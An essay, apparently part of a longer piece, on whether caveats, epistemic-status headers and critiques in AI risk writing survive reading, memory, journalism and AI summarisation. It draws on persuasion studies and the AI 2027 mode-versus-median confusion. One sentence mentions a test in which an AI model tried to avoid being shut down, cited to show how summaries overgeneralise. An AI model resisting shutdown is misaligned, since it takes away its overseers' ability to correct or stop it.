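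Uninvited critics also select, by writing about what they think is wrong and usually about famous targets. A scenario that newspapers discuss will attract someone willing to read its code, but a little-known report may go without a critic for years, however bad it is. A bounty helps a little because anyone who finds a fault can claim it, not just someone the author chose. But $500 is poor pay for work as long as titotal's, so the payment's main value was probably as a public admission that the criticism had merit.

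### Do readers open the critiques?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether readers of AI risk reports open the accompanying critiques, or whether readers who open them end up with more accurate beliefs. There also seem to be no public readership figures for any of these cases.

A few comments on the web pages give a limited picture of how readers responded. Under Carlsmith's list of reviews, one reader praised the format for making it easy to see what the disagreements depended on. Another had opened the spreadsheet and reported a misspelt name in cell A7. Under Lifland's excerpts from his own review, a reader complained that the link to the full document didn't work. One reader of the superforecasters' results thought they deserved much more attention than they were getting.

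Length is an obvious obstacle for readers. Mowshowitz describes the August 2026 report as 186 pages long, and METR's review of the first Opus 4.6 report is 25. But readers can see in a minute from Carlsmith's table of probabilities and objections that his reviewers' estimates range from almost no risk to more than 77 per cent.

Brenner and colleagues' juror study suggests that reading the other side can help, but its participants had both sides in front of them. A link at the end of a report only gives readers the chance to see the other side, and nobody has measured how many do. Researchers could find out by randomly giving readers a report alone, a report with a link to a critique, or a report with the critic's main objection printed beside the claim it concerns.

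Until someone does, an author who wants a critique to inform readers should assume that most will see only the report. For Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, one sentence beside the conclusion would have been enough: "METR agrees that the risk is very low but does not think the evidence given here shows that."

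## Do admissions of doubt make readers more careful or more trusting?

Admissions of doubt can make readers more careful or more trusting, depending partly on what the author admits. In the most closely related experiments, people who read about specific weaknesses in some research believed it less but trusted the researcher about as much as before. When a researcher only came across as humble, people's belief in the research stayed the same. None of these experiments used writing about AI risk.

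### Ezra Klein's question

On a 2021 podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, the journalist Ezra Klein described posts that have "epistemic status, 60%" at the top, followed by "5,000 words of super aggressive argumentation". He asked whether the label makes readers careful, or whether they think the author is wonderfully self-critical and "now I believe him totally". He mentioned Scott Alexander, but added that a lot of people write this way.

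Klein has the same worry about probabilities in general. He recalled that the economist Larry Summers, when he worked in government, would ask colleagues what probability they put on a claim. They would make up a number, and the claim would sound more convincing. Klein also thinks many readers find "1 in 30" more convincing than "a low but real chance", even when the author has no data behind the figure.

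Suppose an essay would leave a reader 90 per cent sure that AI will cause a catastrophe, but its header gives the author's own estimate as 60 per cent. A careful reader comes down towards 60. So does a reader who trusts the author completely and takes the header literally. Klein worries about a third reader, who forgets the number, remembers that the author seemed honest and ends up 95 per cent sure. But a header can also raise belief for a good reason. Someone who took the author for a propagandist and stayed at 10 per cent might reasonably go up to 40 after seeing that the author has doubts.

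There is some evidence for the reaction Klein fears. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, suggest that when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people don't discount the advice enough, partly because they take the disclosure as a sign of honesty. In their experiment, people discounted the advice more if the adviser also said that the law required the disclosure. Similarly, a newcomer to a forum where headers are customary may give an author too much credit for including one.

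*Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion* (Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) found that experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, by 0.28 standard deviations. The study repeated, with 1,018 people, one of the experiments published in 2010 that had found the opposite and seemed to support a stronger version of the worry. In those experiments, people read a restaurant review that awarded four stars either confidently or hesitantly. When they thought the reviewer was a professional critic, they liked the restaurant more after the hesitant version. Scientific American's *The Upside of Uncertainty* attributes this to surprise, since people expect experts to be certain and pay more attention when one hesitates.

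Hesitation alone, then, probably doesn't make an expert more persuasive. But in Klein's case, the author is hesitant for one line and confident for the next 5,000 words, and might benefit from both.

### Does self-criticism earn trust?

Researchers who admit doubts about their own work don't seem to lose the public's trust, but it is less clear that they gain any. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two online studies in German with 702 people in total. In the first, 337 people read an invented interview with a psychologist about one of his old studies. He said either that he now doubted its findings because the study had methodological weaknesses, or that he had no doubts and the study had no weaknesses.

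Readers of the self-critical version thought the psychologist had slightly more integrity and goodwill, but their ratings of his expertise barely changed. His plans for reform mattered much more than his self-criticism. Readers trusted him far more if he told the interviewer he would adopt reforms, such as sharing his data, than if he refused, but promising "many" reforms rather than "some" made no significant difference. A writer who wants to look candid may therefore get as much credit for promising a few reforms as for promising many.

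The first study compared admitting doubt with denying it, so it could not show which had changed people's ratings. Altenmüller and colleagues added a version to the second study in which the researcher said nothing about doubt. The table gives the average ratings from 288 people, on scales from 1 to 6.

| Rating | Denied having doubts | Said nothing about doubts | Admitted doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
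| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

The researcher who called his findings definite lost trust on every measure. There was no statistically significant difference in trust between the one who called them preliminary and the one who didn't say how certain his findings were (the last two columns). An author of an AI risk essay might therefore gain little trust by adding a header that admits uncertainty, but could lose a good deal by claiming there is no room for doubt.

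Two limits of these studies matter for Klein's question. Participants rated the credibility of the researcher's future work, so the ratings don't show whether people stopped believing the findings he had just cast doubt on. The first study also left out 105 people who failed questions on what the researcher had said about his past study and his plans. The results therefore describe readers who took in the admission, and someone skimming a long essay may miss it.

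### Humble people and limited evidence

*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 Americans. In three of them, participants read an article that portrayed an invented scientist as either humble or arrogant. In one article, a colleague describes the scientist as either "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something" or "not afraid to assert what she knows".

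The portrayal had a large effect on trust. In one experiment, 369 people read about research on talking across political divides. Their average trust in the scientist, on a 7-point scale, was 6.46 when the article described the scientist as humble, 5.98 when it didn't mention humility, and 5.33 when it described the scientist as arrogant. Belief in the research followed the same order but varied much less (4.54, 4.36 and 4.17), and only the difference between humble and arrogant was statistically significant. In another experiment, 36 per cent of people who read about a humble climate scientist asked for information on switching to a plant-rich diet, compared with 21 per cent of those who read about an arrogant one.

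Trust and belief rose together here, as Klein feared. But most of the evidence that belief rose comes from comparing humble scientists with arrogant ones. A colleague's praise also differs from a header the author writes.

The fifth study tested something closer to what an author can do. A census-matched sample of 679 people read an interview with a scientist about the benefits of taking a break from social media. In one version the scientist showed personal humility, for example by admitting that the original predictions had been wrong. In a second the scientist described limits of the study's methods, in a third the scientist described limits of its results, and the fourth included none of these admissions.

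| What the scientist expressed | Trust in the scientist (1 to 7) | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

The differences in trust were not statistically significant, perhaps because trust was already near the top of the scale. But belief fell by about half a standard deviation when the scientist described limits of the results, and by about a third of one when the scientist described limits of the methods. Expressing personal humility made the scientist seem humbler but did not change belief. The clinicians in the limitations trial barely reacted to similar information about limitations, but they may have already allowed for it.

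Koetke and colleagues say that describing limits "backfired", and it did for a scientist who wanted people to believe the research. But a reader who learns that a finding may not generalise has a reason to believe it less, so the fall in belief may have been an improvement. The study can't show whether it was, because nobody knows how strongly people should have believed that research.

If the result carries over to AI risk, what an author admits matters more than how modest the author sounds. "I have often been wrong before" is about the author, and readers may like the author for it without changing their view of AI. "My argument depends on AI systems learning to deceive their developers, and I know of only two experiments on that" gives readers a reason to be less sure of the conclusion. "Epistemic status, 60%" is in between, since it is about the claim but leaves out what is wrong with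 the argument.

### When trust and support move apart

Researchers must measure trust and belief in the same experiment to see whether candour makes readers more careful. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) did this in two preregistered UK experiments, reported in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. Each compared a persuasive text with a balanced one that gave pros and cons, described uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

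The first experiment, in April 2021, included 1,959 adults under 50 who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. The persuasive text came from the National Health Service website and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The balanced text treated vaccination as a personal choice, described the results of a typical trial, and said that nobody knew how long immunity would last. In the second experiment, 1,034 adults read about plans for a nuclear power plant. The persuasive text drew on government documents about jobs and low-carbon energy. The balanced text added that nuclear power costs more than renewables, that its waste is hard to store, and that the job estimates were of low quality.

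| | COVID-19 vaccines | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information, persuasive and balanced (1 to 7) | 5.28 and 5.39 | 4.70 and 4.92 |
| Trust in its producers, persuasive and balanced (1 to 7) | 5.16 and 5.28 | 4.35 and 4.63 |
| Difference in trust, in standard deviations | 0.08 and 0.09, not significant | 0.17 and 0.20, significant |
| Effect of the balanced text on attitudes | No significant difference in intention to get vaccinated | Significantly lower support for the plant |

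People trusted the balanced text about nuclear power more but were less inclined to support the plant after reading it. For vaccines, neither trust nor support changed detectably. A larger project on vaccines, however, found the same pattern as the nuclear experiment. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes the project's preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. According to the title of the resulting article, openness about the vaccines' negative features "decreases acceptance but increases trust".

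The nuclear result doesn't prove that candour itself made people more careful. The balanced text included new facts that counted against the plant, which could have lowered support even among people who didn't notice the text's candid tone. Kerr and colleagues also didn't ask about support beforehand, so we can't tell whether the persuasive text raised it, the balanced one lowered it, or both. Neither text had a named author for readers to admire, so the experiment is a weak test of Klein's worry about people who put headers on their own arguments.

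The effect on trust also depended on what readers already thought. People who were sceptical of vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one. The 14 per cent of the vaccine sample with the most favourable views trusted the persuasive text slightly more. If AI risk is similar, honest caveats will gain trust mainly among readers who doubt an essay's conclusion, whether the essay is alarming or reassuring. Persuaders most want to win over those readers, so they also have a reason to add caveats.

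Neither trust nor support shows which readers of the nuclear texts reached the better conclusion. Lower support for the plant is an improvement only if the persuasive text had left readers too favourable to it, and the trust ratings can't show whether that happened. Researchers can measure accuracy only when they know the right answer, such as how much money is in a jar.

### What disclosure does to the person disclosing

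Disclosure can also change what the author says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) examines advisers with a conflict of interest, and Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 student participants had to estimate the value of six jars of coins. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. Before answering, they read advice from another student, who had examined the jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30.

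Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and for some of these advisers, this was printed on the advice sheet in large, bold type. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
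| Advice above the adviser's own best guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers who knew that their conflict of interest would be disclosed exaggerated more than twice as much as those who could hide it. Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00, but the typical gap between the advice and the estimate grew by only $2.47, an increase that could have been due to chance. Estimators who were told of the conflict made larger errors than those who were not.

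The averages alone would not have shown this. With disclosure, the average estimate was within two cents of the jars' true average value. Students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice raised the average toward the true value even though individual estimates were further off. An experiment on AI risk could likewise find that readers' average belief was about right when most readers were badly wrong.

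Because the underestimation complicated the results, Cain and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator had the same adviser throughout and got much better information than in the first experiment. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who were paid for high estimates suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

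Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published the house-price research in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sunita Sah repeated the main experiment in 2019. Both studies found that disclosure made advisers exaggerate more. Neither found much evidence that disclosure changed the accuracy of the estimates, but when Sah pooled the two, estimators earned less with disclosure than without it. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the effect on the people they advise.

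Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerate more. One is strategic, because an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing. Many advisers feel some duty to the people they advise, but misleading those people may seem fair once they have been warned.

### How far the comparison with caveats goes

Other researchers have found conditions in which disclosure makes advice less biased. Cain and Banker (2020) discuss three examples in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found this effect when advisers could build a reputation and listeners got feedback, Church and Kuang when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

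Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers that the true value was within a narrow range, and many gave advice outside it, so listeners could often see from the feedback that the adviser had lied. Cain and Banker argue that most bias in medicine is unintentional and hard to prove. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is good and also applies to AI risk. Nobody can look up the true probability of catastrophe, and a writer who overstates it may sincerely believe the estimate.

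Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

In other ways, AI risk writers are unlike the students with the coin jars. Most choose whether to include a caveat, and few earn more for each percentage point they add to a reader's belief. Many also write under their own names for returning readers. A good caveat is also more useful than the warning on the advice sheets, which showed estimators which way the advice might lean but not by how much. If an adviser had written "I have added $7 to my best guess", the estimators could have subtracted it. "Epistemic status, 60%" comes closer to this, because readers can compare the author's own estimate with the forceful argument below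 it.

Moral licensing is the part of the comparison that fits best. An author who has written "60%" at the top may feel free to argue as if the figure were 95%, since readers have been warned. Raemon defends headers by describing the same freedom more favourably, saying they let an author state the doubt once and then write plainly. This freedom saves readers effort when the author uses it to write plainly, but gives them more to correct when the author exaggerates.

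Nobody appears to have tested whether headers make writers exaggerate. Researchers could ask people to write short essays on AI risk, telling half of them in advance that a header stating their confidence level will appear at the top. Comparing the two groups of essays would show whether expecting a header changes how people write. To measure the effect on readers, the researchers could show each essay to some people with a header and to others without one.

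### When more trust is deserved

Readers are right to trust an author more because of a caveat if authors who admit doubts leave less out. Klein's worry assumes that this extra trust is a mistake. Kerr and colleagues distinguish readers' trust from an author's trustworthiness, and note that people can trust an author too little as well as too much. A caveat that brings readers' trust closer to what the author deserves helps them, even if it makes them believe more of the essay.

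Readers can also trust an author too much for admitting doubt. In the earlier signalling example, caveats justified only a little extra trust, and none once everyone included them, so a reader who becomes almost certain that the author is candid is too trusting. The experiments on humble scientists can't show whether people trusted them too much, because the scientists were invented and had no real record of candour to compare with the ratings.

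Researchers could use real essays to test whether those that admit doubt also mention more of the important considerations against their claims. They could collect a few hundred essays on AI risk, some with admissions of doubt and some without, and match them for length, since a longer essay has more room for both caveats and objections. Before seeing the essays, a panel of people who disagree about AI would list the most important considerations against each main claim. The researchers would then count how many of these each essay mentions, treating vague admissions such as "I could be wrong" separately from specific ones.

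Readers would guess what share of the important objections each essay covers. Some would see the essay as published, and others a copy without the admission of doubt. Suppose essays with admissions actually cover 50 per cent of the objections and other essays cover 30. If the admission raises guesses from 30 to 50 per cent, readers are giving it the right amount of credit. If it raises them to 80, readers are giving it too much. If both kinds of essay actually cover 30 per cent, any rise is the misplaced trust that Klein described.

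## Do caveats survive memory, retelling and summary?

Readers forget caveats, journalists leave them out, and AI models drop them from summaries. A caveat is most likely to last when it is part of the claim, so that people can't easily repeat the claim without it. The evidence on memory comes from decades of persuasion experiments. The best evidence on retelling in AI risk writing is a single case, the scenario *AI 2027*.

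### How a reason for doubt wears off

People often remember a claim after forgetting where they got it, which is known as source amnesia. Suppose an alarming essay on AI ends with a note that its main argument rests on one unreplicated experiment, and the reader is unconvinced. A month later the argument comes up in conversation. The reader doesn't think of the note and now finds the argument fairly persuasive. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect.

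Researchers first noticed the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time, when they studied an army propaganda film shown to American soldiers in the Second World War. The film had a larger effect on soldiers' opinions after nine weeks than after five days. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at first suspected that people forget an untrustworthy source. But participants in later experiments could still remember the source, so the researchers proposed that people gradually stop associating the message with it. On that account, a reader may remember an argument without thinking of its caveat, even if they could recall the caveat when asked.

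*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets from experiments in which participants received a persuasive message along with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source or a note declaring the conclusion false. Researchers measured opinions soon afterwards and again later, on average more than two weeks apart. Persuasion rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the two measurements, but opinions shifted by the same amount among people who had received no message, so there was no general tendency for discounted messages to become more persuasive over time.

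The effect did appear when the reason to discount the message came after it and people were able and motivated to think about what they read. The table shows the average change in persuasion over time, in standard deviations.

| Participants | Reason to discount came before the message | Reason to discount came after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Received the message once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Received the message more than once | -0.06 | 0.24 |
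| Knew little or a moderate amount about the topic | -0.06 | 0.05 |
| Knew a lot about the topic | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Only the 0.24 and the 0.25 are statistically distinguishable from zero. A rise of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

At the later measurement, eleven data sets recorded how many participants could recall or recognise the reason to discount the message. In ten of them, fewer than one in ten participants could. The sleeper effect was larger where fewer people remembered the reason.

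An epistemic-status header comes before the argument, and a limitations section usually comes after it. If these results carry over, the effect of a closing note is more likely to wear off than that of a header, especially among readers who follow the subject closely. That doesn't make the header better, because the table shows how much opinions changed, and a warning that never affected readers would show no loss of effect. Kumkale and Albarracín discuss a theory that people who see the warning first may find merit in the arguments anyway and ignore the warning.

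Some of the experiments included a group that received no message, so we can check how well the warnings worked at first. Where the reason to discount came last and participants were able and motivated, they were initially only 0.11 standard deviations more persuaded than people who hadn't received the message. In the other experiments, the figure was 0.29. Giving the reason last therefore worked better at first, but a later rise of 0.25 would cancel that advantage. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of experiments. An author with enough space might therefore use both a header to put readers on guard and a closing note to correct whatever impression the argument has left.

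Most participants in these experiments were American students, and half of the groups given a reason to discount the message had 27 people or fewer. The reasons were also harsher than most authors' caveats, since few essayists end by saying their own conclusion is false. The closest match to an AI risk essay is a 1963 study by Papageorgis, who put reservations in the body of the message. Persuasion later fell by 0.09 standard deviations for a message about oil deposits and rose by 0.24 for one about life expectancy. Both estimates are uncertain enough to allow a large change in either direction, so they can't show whether caveats placed beside a claim last longer.

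Readers may also keep trusting an author after they forget how weak the arguments were. *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes a different sleeper effect, in which weak messages from credible communicators become more persuasive over time. An essay headed "speculative" could have this effect if the header makes readers trust the author and the arguments are as weak as the author admits. Ezra Klein's worry about modest headers would then apply even to readers who were suitably careful when they read the essay.

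### How *AI 2027* became a prediction for 2027

Besides being forgotten, a caveat can fail to reach most people at all, as *AI 2027* shows. The scenario's AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027. In the second sentence of the web edition, the AI Futures Project calls the scenario the authors' "best guess" about the future. The authors explained in the first footnote, attached to that sentence, that their median dates were somewhat later than the scenario's.

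The mismatch arose while the team was writing. In AXRP's August 2026 podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that the timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the project began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had shifted to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. But the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, possibly the most likely, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

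A forecaster's mode is the year they think most likely, while their median is the date by which they think the event has an even chance of happening. Suppose someone gives these invented chances for the arrival of AGI.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
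| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| Later or never | 37% | |

The mode is 2027, because no other year has as high a chance. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. Forecasts of AGI often have this lopsided shape, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take decades. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 70 per cent chance that the year will end without AGI. A reporter who read "2027" in an old article and "2029" in a new one might report a two-year delay, although the forecast hadn't changed.

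News outlets made a similar mistake in early 2026, after the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model. In a correction that January, Lifland and colleagues complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident in 2027. They also objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the mode of the earlier forecast with a date the new model produced from median settings.

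The comparison exaggerated how far the authors had moved, because it set the old mode of 2027 against the new median of 2030, a gap of three years. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two years, from 2028 to about 2030. In the AXRP interview, Lifland puts the new mode at around 2028 or 2029, one or two years later than the old one. The newspapers also attributed the model's displayed dates to Kokotajlo, but the website had calculated them with Lifland's settings, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did.

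Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and only in one of two endings. Lifland says in the interview that the team added the other ending partly because they worried a single ending would make them look too confident. But both endings share the same story until AI is rapidly improving itself in 2027, so the second ending showed doubt about the outcome but not about the date.

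### Careless readers or a misleading title?

One explanation is that readers ignore caveats whatever authors do. Besides the footnote, the authors added a paragraph to the foreword on 22 November 2025, before the articles appeared, stating that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat longer. At the launch, Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* had suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, about four futures in five would be slower. A note beside the new model's graphs identified the settings as Lifland's, but journalists still took them for Kokotajlo's.

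The other explanation is that the title and format led people into the mistake. Anyone who repeated the title repeated the year, but the medians were in a footnote that readers had to open. The wording could also confuse a careful reader. After describing how fast AI improves "over the course of 2027", the authors say that this is roughly their median guess. They meant the pace, but someone who had missed the footnote could easily think they meant the year. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's podcast that the scenario was just one of many possible futures, but also that it was the one "that seems most likely to us". A listener may hear "most likely" as "likely", although the most likely of many detailed stories can still be very improbable.

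Lifland and colleagues accept part of the blame. They call the comparison of mode and median wrong but "tricky", because they had not reported the old medians or the new mode very prominently. People focused on timelines more than the team had expected, and Lifland says in the AXRP interview that the name was "definitely a contributing factor". He thinks the attention did some good, since many readers began to take seriously the possibility that AGI could arrive soon. But others fixated on 2027 itself, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median.

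The second explanation seems more useful, because the journalists' mistakes followed a pattern. They repeated the most prominent number and dropped the words that explained what kind of number it was. Authors can plan for this, as the AI Futures Project did when it changed the model's default display to Kokotajlo's settings, so that people who attribute the dates to him will be right. The case can't prove that another title would have worked better, since nobody tested one, and a vaguer title might have attracted fewer readers.

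A footnote can easily get lost, even when authors retell their own work. In the foreword to the PDF edition, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) warn that much of the scenario is guesswork, but they don't mention their median forecasts. The first footnote in that edition is about people's reluctance to let AI make purchases without asking. Someone who read the PDF and checked its first footnote would not have learned when the authors expected AGI.

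The mistake may also affect how people judge the forecast later. At the time of the interview, Lifland believed that Kokotajlo still gave about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without AGI, someone who knows that figure should think only slightly less of Kokotajlo as a forecaster, but someone who knows only the title will probably think the prediction failed. The team's newest scenario, *AI 2040*, also has a year in its title.

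### Do caveats spoil a story?

Journalists might leave out caveats because they expect them to bore or confuse readers. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, tested whether caveats do this. In three experiments, participants read science news reports with and without caveats such as "Further research is needed to validate the results", and rated how cautious or confident the researchers seemed and how interesting and comprehensible the reports were. The reports with caveats seemed more cautious, but readers found them just as interesting and easy to understand.

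A reporter who cuts a caveat to keep readers interested may be giving up accuracy without holding their interest any better. These readers noticed even a stock phrase, which is also evidence against the idea that readers ignore caveats whatever authors do. But noticing the researchers' caution may not have made them less sure of the findings, as the limitations trial by Yavchitz and colleagues suggests.

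*AI 2027* was also a harder case than the news reports in these experiments. A reporter can add the four words "further research is needed" to a story. To explain that 2027 was a mode, the reporter has to understand some statistics and teach them to readers. But "The authors thought it would probably take longer" would have conveyed the caveat in eight words.

### What AI summaries leave out

AI models can remove caveats in much the same way when they summarise a text. They may shorten "in one test, a model tried to avoid being shut down" to "AI models try to avoid being shut down". Every word of the summary has some basis in the original, but the summary presents a single result as a general rule.

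In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models included ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B. Most models' summaries stated broader conclusions than the original texts, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, this happened in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

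Those rates describe models released by early 2025 and should not be applied to the much stronger ones that have since replaced them. Greater ability doesn't guarantee better summaries, since the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones. The study also used scientific texts, which often state the limits of a finding explicitly. An essay on AI risk may have its only caveat in a header or footnote, which a model could miss if someone pastes in just the main text.

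Before publishing, an author can ask several current models to summarize the draft in two sentences, ten times each, and count how often the main caveat appears. If it appears in only three summaries out of ten, the author can move it into the sentence that states the conclusion and try again. The test takes a few minutes and gives a rough idea of what a hurried human reader might remember.

### Where to put a caveat

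A caveat is more likely to be lost when a text passes through several stages. Suppose an argument reaches someone through a news story, then an AI summary, then a month of memory, and a separate caveat has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each stage. Its chance of surviving all three is only 34 per cent. If moving the caveat into the claim raised its chance at each stage to 95 per cent, its chance of surviving all three would be 86 per cent. These figures are invented, and no experiment has followed one caveat through all three stages, but they illustrate why a modest improvement in wording can matter a great deal.

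The title reaches the most people, because they repeat it even when they haven't read the text. It has little room for caveats, so avoiding a misleading claim there works better than qualifying one. A scenario called "AI 2027" needs a correction that doesn't fit in the title. A title without a date would have needed no correction, and one such as "AI Before 2035?" would at least have prompted readers to ask how likely that was.

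People also readily repeat a headline number, but *AI 2027* shows that they may leave out what it measures. Authors should therefore choose a number that is still roughly right when someone repeats it without explanation. If people are going to treat any date as the one the author expects, the median will usually mislead them less than the mode. In the invented forecast, 2029 is a better single answer than 2027, because the author thinks AGI is about as likely to come before 2029 as after it. The author should then report the same measure in every update, so that reporters can compare the dates directly.

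The claim sentence itself is probably the safest place. Compare these two ways of stating the invented forecast:

> AGI arrives in 2027.¹
>
> There is about a 30 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027.

Anyone who quotes the first sentence will lose the footnote without noticing. The second sentence contains its own caveat, so a writer has to delete the "30 per cent chance" to make it sound certain, and an editor or reader who checks the original can see the deletion. A reader who remembers only the gist may still forget the number, but they haven't read an unqualified version that they could remember instead.

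Putting a caveat in the same sentence as the claim works only if the caveat is short. An author can write "if companies keep scaling at the present rate" beside a forecast, but an account of how they searched for objections and which ones they left out won't fit. That account still needs a header or an appendix, and most people who hear about the essay second-hand will never learn what it says. If the left-out objections would change the conclusion, the author should lower the number in the claim sentence to reflect them, because those people may hear only the number.
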